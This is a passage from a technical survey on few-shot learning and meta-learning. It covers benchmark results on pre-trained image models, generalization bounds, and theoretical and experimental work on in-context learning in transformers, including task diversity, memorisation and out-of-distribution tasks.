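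Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, using FewTrans, a benchmark of ten data sets. Among ten one-shot tasks from the same satellite-image collection, the best learning rate for the main network varied 25-fold. One image per class left none to hold out for validation, so they adapted the model with every setting on a grid and averaged the predictions. On 50 such tasks, this gave about 70.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the best single setting and 60.0% for the average setting. Accuracy also depended on the choice of images, ranging from below 50% to above 80% on one-shot satellite tasks.

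In FewTrans, accuracy varied more with the pre-trained model than with the fine-tuning method. With the same fine-tuning, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% for an older network trained on about a million labelled photographs to 85.3% for DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. With the pre-trained model fixed, eight fine-tuning methods scored between 81.0% and 82.3%.

The trade-off between familiar and new classes persists in newer models. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify pictures given only the names of the classes. Every method designed to adapt CLIP from a few examples did better than the unadapted model on the classes it adapted to, but worse on other classes from the same data set.

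Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, trained three few-shot methods, including prototypical networks, on each of eight data sets and tested them on all the others. Compared with training only on the support set, pre-training on other classes of the same data set added 33.41 points, and pre-training on a different data set added 23.75. They call the first case "in-domain", but it is still a shift, though a milder one, in the sense of Setlur and colleagues, because the training and test classes are disjoint.

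Changing collections lowered accuracy by only a further 2 to 3 points for everyday photographs, but by much more for specialised material such as musical notation and historical scripts. Accuracy also depended on the source collection, which the averages don't show. For 20-way, five-shot tasks on handwritten characters, pre-training on other characters from the same collection gave 61.7%, while pre-training on other collections gave between 45.5% and 72.6%. Ranking the sources by measured similarity before any pre-training typically found one within 1.4 points of the best. The experiments used small images and short training runs, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large models.

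### Whether any bound predicted these gaps

None of the bounds in the earlier sections predicts the size of the measured gaps. If training and test classes share no images, the KL divergence from 𝒯 to 𝒰 is infinite and the total variation distance between any training task and any test task is 1. The theorem of Fallah and colleagues then allows the loss to change by its whole range. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues give an inequality with a term for the distance between collections, but use it only as a guide because its underlying theory does not cover few-shot tasks with disjoint classes.

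Treating the 64 training classes as a random draw from a larger pool avoids the infinite divergence. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, but 64 classes contain only 12 non-overlapping groups of five, so they count as 12 independent tasks. Even for a single rule fixed in advance, the inequality allows a gap of 35 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the methods in these comparisons often differ by one or two points.

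In *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025), Guan, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2022 stability bounds, tried to predict which method would perform better rather than the size of the generalization gap. They adapted Maurer's stability theorem and concluded that MAML-like methods have a tighter bound than an ordinary classifier if N²K′ < C, where N is the number of classes in a task, K′ the number of images per class in a task, and C the number of training classes. For one-shot tasks on handwritten characters, N²K′ is 50 and C is 1,623, which makes the main term of the bound about 5.7 times smaller for meta-learning. But with correct labels, the ordinary classifier scored 94.51% on these tasks and MAML scored 94.46%. On miniImageNet, they scored 47.04% and 46.81%.

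The condition assumes equal labelling effort, which leaves the ordinary classifier with many more wrong labels because it has to tell 1,623 classes apart instead of five. If both learners have equally accurate labels, the main term in the same formulas is about 3.2 times larger for meta-learning than for the ordinary classifier. But when 30% of the labels were wrong for both, MAML scored 80.72% and the ordinary classifier 64.65%, so the formulas rank the two methods in the wrong order in that case. The bound for the ordinary classifier also covers only new images of the training classes, not new classes.

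The theory was better at predicting how performance changes with the amount of data. In the 2023 experiments on Meta-Dataset, the error fell as a power of the number of training classes, while adding images to each class soon stopped helping. This fits the rule that more samples per task cannot replace more tasks. But on handwritten characters and images of skin lesions, the error first fell and then rose as the ImageNet training set grew, whereas a fixed mismatch term would only make it level off. In the Gaussian example, the risk also rose when 90 tasks with the wrong centre were added to ten with the right one, but that calculation required knowing both centres.

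## Transformers that adapt in context

The pre-trained image models in the last section mostly adapted to new tasks by changing their weights. A transformer, a network that processes a sequence and combines information from its positions, can adapt using only the examples in its prompt, without changing any weights. This is *in-context learning*, the fifth form of the adaptation rule, in which θ is the complete set of weights.

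### The prompt as the task's sample

The simplest case shows how fixed weights can adapt. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, study a simplified one-layer transformer that predicts W · x for a query x, where

W = θ · (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

and θ is a table with d rows and d columns. The average of the yⱼxⱼ is the negative gradient of the squared loss at W = 0 (up to a constant factor). The network thus takes one gradient step from zero, and θ sets the step size. MAML learns the starting point and usually fixes the step size, while this model does the reverse.

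A language model trains by predicting each item of a sequence from the items before it. For a prompt made of examples, the pretraining loss is therefore

L̂(θ) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(prediction for xᵢⱼ from the first j−1 examples of task i, yᵢⱼ).

The quantities match those of the earlier sections.

| Meta-learning | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| Number of training tasks, n | number of distinct pretraining tasks |
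| Samples per task, m | number of examples in the prompt |
| Adaptation rule | one pass of the prompt through the network |
| Empirical meta-risk | pretraining loss |
| Population meta-risk | average loss on prompts from new tasks |

The pretraining loss averages over all prompt lengths up to m, so minimizing it favors a θ that adapts well whether the prompt has one example or fifteen. Masked language models instead learn to predict one hidden item from all the others. When the items are examples, this is Maurer's leave-one-out estimator. Liu and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for both training methods, which performed about equally well in their function-learning experiments.

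### How many tasks a one-layer model needs

Wu and colleagues analyse tasks that are each a linear regression with weights drawn from a normal distribution. The learner takes one optimisation step on each of n independent tasks to try to find the best θ. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess meta-risk is at most of order d²/n in the worst case, when the inputs vary equally in all d directions. θ has d² entries, so this corresponds to about one task per entry.

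Far fewer tasks are enough if a few directions account for most of the variation. When the variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound is of order (m² + ln² n)/n up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of d. For d = 100, m = 10 and 100,000 tasks, with constants of 1 and the logarithms included, the worst-case bound is about 1.2, which is vacuous because always predicting zero has a loss of at most 1. The bound with halving variances is about 0.02.

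A θ learned at one prompt length is not the best θ for other lengths. Suppose d = 8, the task weights and the inputs have variance 1, and the label noise has variance 0.25. By the paper's formula, the best θ for m examples multiplies the average of the yⱼxⱼ by m/(m + 9.25). A model pretrained with 16 examples per prompt uses the factor 0.63, which leaves 37% of the signal unexplained. With 64 examples, the same θ leaves 19%, while the best θ for that length would leave 13%. Even with unlimited examples, the θ learned at 16 leaves 13%, because it shrinks the estimate by the same factor at every length.

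Wu and colleagues describe the pretrained model as nearly Bayes-optimal when the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts, which is fair for noisy problems. In the example, with a noise variance of 8, one step leaves 52% of the signal unexplained and the best rule leaves about 40%. But with a noise variance of 0.25, ordinary least squares leaves only 3.6%, a tenth of what the single step leaves. Networks with more layers can carry out several steps, so this weakness is specific to the one-layer model. The proof also relies on a simplified parametrisation that makes the loss convex in θ, whereas the loss of an ordinary attention layer is not convex.

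### What pretraining can and cannot reduce

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error that pretraining can remove from the error that remains. For squared loss, the meta-risk apart from label noise is the sum of two terms:

- The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and that of the best possible rule for the environment.
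- The *posterior variance* is the error of that best rule, which remains because a few examples do not fully determine the task.

In the Gaussian example, the meta-risk was 4.5 + 0.5/n, the sum of the noise (4), the posterior variance (0.5) and the Bayes gap (0.5/n). Pretraining on more tasks reduces only the Bayes gap, and the posterior variance falls only if the prompt contains more examples.

The paper bounds the gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. Let q be the number of features the network computes from each example and D the number of input and label coordinates. If the best rule changes smoothly with its inputs, the gap is at most of order

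q^(−2/D) + q/(nm) + 1/n,

up to logarithms. More features make the best rule easier to approximate but harder to estimate. With the best q the bound becomes (nm)^(−2/(D+2)) + 1/n. For eight inputs and one label, D is 9, so halving the first term takes about 45 times as much data.

This bound avoids the error in the earlier bounds that divided everything by nm, because it also contains the term 1/n. Surprisingly, this term does not depend on q. Longer prompts give the learner no information about tasks it has not seen, so one would expect a larger network to need more tasks however long the prompts are. The theorem also limits the size of the network's weights, which may be enough to remove that need.

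The corresponding term in *Learning to Infer* does depend on the size of the network. The paper trains networks on simulated data sets to estimate the parameters of a statistical model. These networks are not transformers. They encode each observation, average the results and refine the estimate by going through the data again, but they too adapt without changing their weights. The average squared distance between the network's estimate and the maximum-likelihood estimate is at most of order

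b((ln m)² + ln n)/n + e² + 1/m² + the optimisation error,

where b is the number of weights and e is the accuracy with which such a network can approximate the classical method. The first term falls as 1/n, up to a logarithm. No number of tasks reduces the others. The rate is 1/n instead of 1/√n because the loss is squared, as in the Gaussian example.

To match the precision of maximum likelihood, the total must be much smaller than 1/m. For the smoothest models, the paper shows that about m(ln m)^(c+5) tasks are enough, where c is the number of coordinates in one observation plus the number of parameters to be estimated. The paper calls this nearly linear in m, but for m = 100 and c = 2 it is about 4.4 million tasks, which simulation can supply. The guarantee is for the average error over the simulated tasks, so the error can be larger for parameter values that the simulation rarely produces.

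### Several types of task

Wakayama and Suzuki also let the environment mix several types of task, such as linear and curved functions, so the best rule must identify both the type and the function. They prove that if each new example favours the true type on average, the error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples needed to identify the type grows only with the logarithm of the number of types.

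They tested this with a standard transformer (the GPT-2 architecture) on a mixture of two types. After about three examples, its error was close to that of a rule that was given the type. They also measured the Bayes gap for various n and m. A formula that combined 1/n with a power of nm accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only n or only m accounted for 3% or less. The combined formula had an advantage in this comparison, since n and m both varied in the data and it had one more free parameter, but the gap clearly depended on both.

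If this carries over to practical benchmarks, tests with very few examples mainly measure whether a model recognises the type of task, while tests with longer prompts also measure how well it learns within that type.

### Learning a subspace in context

In these theorems the tasks need not share a subspace. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* studies whether a transformer can learn a shared subspace during pretraining and then use it. Each task has two classes centred at μ and −μ, and each data point is its class centre plus noise of variance 1 in each of d coordinates. All the vectors μ have length R and lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. The network has the same form as the model of Wu and colleagues, but it predicts the label as the sign of W · x.

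Up to constants, these are the numbers of examples needed from a new task to reach a small fixed error rate:

| Learner | Examples needed | d = 200,000, k = 2,000, R² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the new task | d/R⁴ | 500 |
| Is given the subspace | k/R⁴ | 5 |
| Pretrained transformer | k/R⁴, up to logarithms | 5, times a logarithmic factor |

The proof suggests that the learned θ behaves much like a projection onto the shared subspace, so the transformer removes the noise outside the subspace, averages the examples to estimate μ, and classifies the query.

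The logarithmic factor includes the fourth power of ln(n/δ), which is about 150,000 for the 20 million pretraining tasks that this example requires. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any advantage over a learner that sees only the new task, even though that learner needs a hundred times as many examples as one that is given the subspace. In experiments with d = 500, k = 30 and 20,000 pretraining tasks, however, the transformer was nearly as accurate as averaging with the subspace given, and it did better than two methods that were not given the subspace.

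Pretraining needs about dk/R² tasks with d/R² examples each, or 10,000 examples per task in the table's example. This is 20 times as many as a learner needs to solve one of those tasks alone, so the theorem, like that of Du and colleagues, suits large pretraining tasks followed by a small new one. The paper describes the number of tasks and the number of examples per task as independent of d, but this holds only if R²/d stays fixed, so R must grow with d, which makes each task easier. If R is fixed, both numbers grow in proportion to d.

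### From memorising tasks to solving new ones

All these theorems limit what θ can be, but a large transformer has room to store its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers do this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew n weight vectors from an eight-dimensional normal distribution, each defining a regression task, and pretrained transformers only on prompts of up to 16 examples from these tasks. Each prompt used fresh inputs and noise. They kept the number of prompts at 128 million as they varied n, so with n = 32,768 each task appeared in about 3,900 prompts.

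They compared the network with two ideal rules. The first stores the n training vectors, computes how probable each prompt's examples are under each vector, and averages the vectors with weights proportional to those probabilities. No rule has a lower pretraining loss. The second is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of W. It is the best rule for new vectors from the normal distribution and does not use the n training tasks.

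With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did badly on new tasks, and its loss matched that of the memorising rule. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and it needed far fewer tasks to do so than the memorising rule did. The memorising rule can do well on a new task only if one of its stored vectors is close to the new task's vector. In eight dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest stored vector takes about 256 times as many tasks.

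Adding prompts per task without adding tasks brought the network closer to the memorising rule when there were few tasks, and closer to ridge regression when there were many. The switch happened somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

This memorisation is harder to detect than the kind Yin and colleagues studied, in which the network ignores the sample. The memorising rule uses the sample to identify which stored task it came from, and adapts well to every training task. Scoring on held-out queries does not reveal the problem, because those queries come from the same tasks.

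The results also raise a problem for theorems about the θ that minimises the pretraining loss. Above the threshold, the networks did better on new tasks because they had not minimised this loss. If the network is large enough, the θ that minimises the loss memorises the pretraining tasks, and a bound can exclude this only by limiting the size of the network or its weights. The one-layer model of Wu and colleagues has only 64 weights when d = 8, so it cannot store thousands of tasks.

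The other experiments fit this account. Deeper or wider networks had a higher threshold, and weight decay lowered it. In a smaller network the threshold was about 2,900 tasks. When such a network trained on 1,024 tasks or fewer, it first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, so stopping early would have given a more general rule. The turning point came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to √n.

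Azizian and Hasan (2026) point out in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that later studies found very different numbers of tasks at the threshold in other settings.

### Tasks from outside the pretraining distribution

Raventós and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same normal distribution as their training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew them from a different distribution. Their tasks are linear regressions in ten dimensions whose weight vectors have length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. Pretraining tasks came only from a cap, the set of points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. They pretrained twelve transformers, with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each with 50 examples on tasks from all over the sphere.

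With φ below about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With label noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. The optimal rule for the networks' own environment never produces a weight vector outside the cap, so the networks above the threshold did better than that rule at the opposite pole.

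The extrapolation covers less of the sphere than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere, and a 135° cap more than 99%. With the 120° cap, tasks at the opposite pole were still at least 55° from any training task. The share of the sphere in the cap does not explain the transition, because the transition also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap contains only 75% of the sphere. Changing the network's depth between two and ten layers also made no difference.

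Specialising also helps when there are few examples. Least squares cannot determine ten weights from fewer than ten examples, and in that range networks pretrained on small caps did better on tasks from their own cap. With many examples, the network for the 15° cap did worse than least squares. This is the same trade-off as in the Gaussian example, where a learned centre helps until the sample is large or the centre is wrong.

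Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 as well as the cap, which took 480 networks in all. They found three outcomes:

| Pretraining tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks at the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | poor | poor |
| Many, from a small cap | good | poor |
| Many, from a large cap | good | good |

A larger cap with the same number of tasks can therefore hurt, because the tasks are spread more thinly. The learner needs both the task-level error, which n controls, and the shift, which φ controls, to be small.

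Transitions of this kind also appeared at 135° in classification, and at 60° or 135°, depending on how the weights were drawn, when the tasks were small non-linear networks. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed under other shifts, such as when the inputs had a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and labels changed, or when the new weight vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors. For inputs from a new distribution, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap grows at most in proportion to a Wasserstein distance, similar to the bound for shifted environments in the earlier section.

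### Rare tasks in the pretraining distribution

A designer who can choose the pretraining tasks could include some unusual ones. Azizian and Hasan analyse what this gains and costs. Their first result concerns the ideal rule for the environment and a new task whose probability density in that environment is p. The error in identifying the task from m examples is at most of order

ln(1/p)/m,

plus a term of order (ln m)/m that does not depend on the environment.

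Suppose a task is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1 in the environment. If the distribution is normal, a task at 10 has ln(1/p) = 50.9. If it is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which produces extreme values much more often, ln(1/p) is 9.7. The same guarantee for this task therefore requires about five times as many examples in the normal environment. At 1, a more typical task, ln(1/p) is lower for the normal distribution (1.4) than for the t-distribution (1.8).

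Their second result bounds the gap between pretraining loss and population meta-risk. The bound grows as the tail gets heavier and as the examples within a prompt depend more strongly on each other, so a learner needs more tasks.

Experiments with linear regression and 64 examples per prompt agreed with both results. When the number of pretraining tasks was unlimited, pretraining on normally distributed tasks gave the lowest error if the test tasks were close to the training tasks, and pretraining on heavy-tailed tasks gave the lowest error if the shift was large. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. In another experiment, the networks predicted the next value of a random process with a long memory. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence on past values was strong, but barely changed it when the dependence was weak.

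For independent examples, Wakayama and Suzuki's (2026) bound falls as the prompt length m grows, while Azizian and Hasan's (2026) bound rises and therefore requires n to be much larger than m. Both are upper bounds, so they do not contradict each other, but neither determines how to divide a fixed amount of data between tasks and examples.

### What carries over to language models

The tasks in these experiments were mostly regressions with a known distribution and a few inputs, and most of the networks had between two and ten layers. None of the experiments used a model trained on text. The results apply most directly to models that make predictions from small tables of data. Azizian and Hasan note that these models also learn from many separate data sets.

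Text does not come divided into tasks, so nobody can count the number of tasks, n, for a language model. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that large models are trained on so much text that only the posterior variance matters in practice, but the amount of text corresponds at best to nm, the total number of samples. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on 128 million prompts still memorised when the prompts came from too few tasks. They also point out that pretraining text contains very few examples in the form of a prompt, and that the data sets meant to fill this gap cover only a few domains.

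The numerical thresholds for these networks do not carry over to language models. A language model is far larger, which should raise the threshold, but its training text also contains many more kinds of task.

Some theorems also depend on conditions that text does not meet. Wakayama and Suzuki can give every example equal attention because the order of independent examples carries no information, but the order of sentences in a text usually does. Their decomposition of the risk holds for any architecture, so any model with squared loss has an error that only more examples can reduce. Applying the decomposition to a language model, however, requires defining the environment.

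Azizian and Hasan suggest that a pretraining mixture with many rare kinds of task may help a language model learn in context, up to a point. They cite experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which making the training data heavier-tailed improved in-context learning at first and then made it worse. Those experiments used images of handwritten characters, so the idea is still a hypothesis for text.
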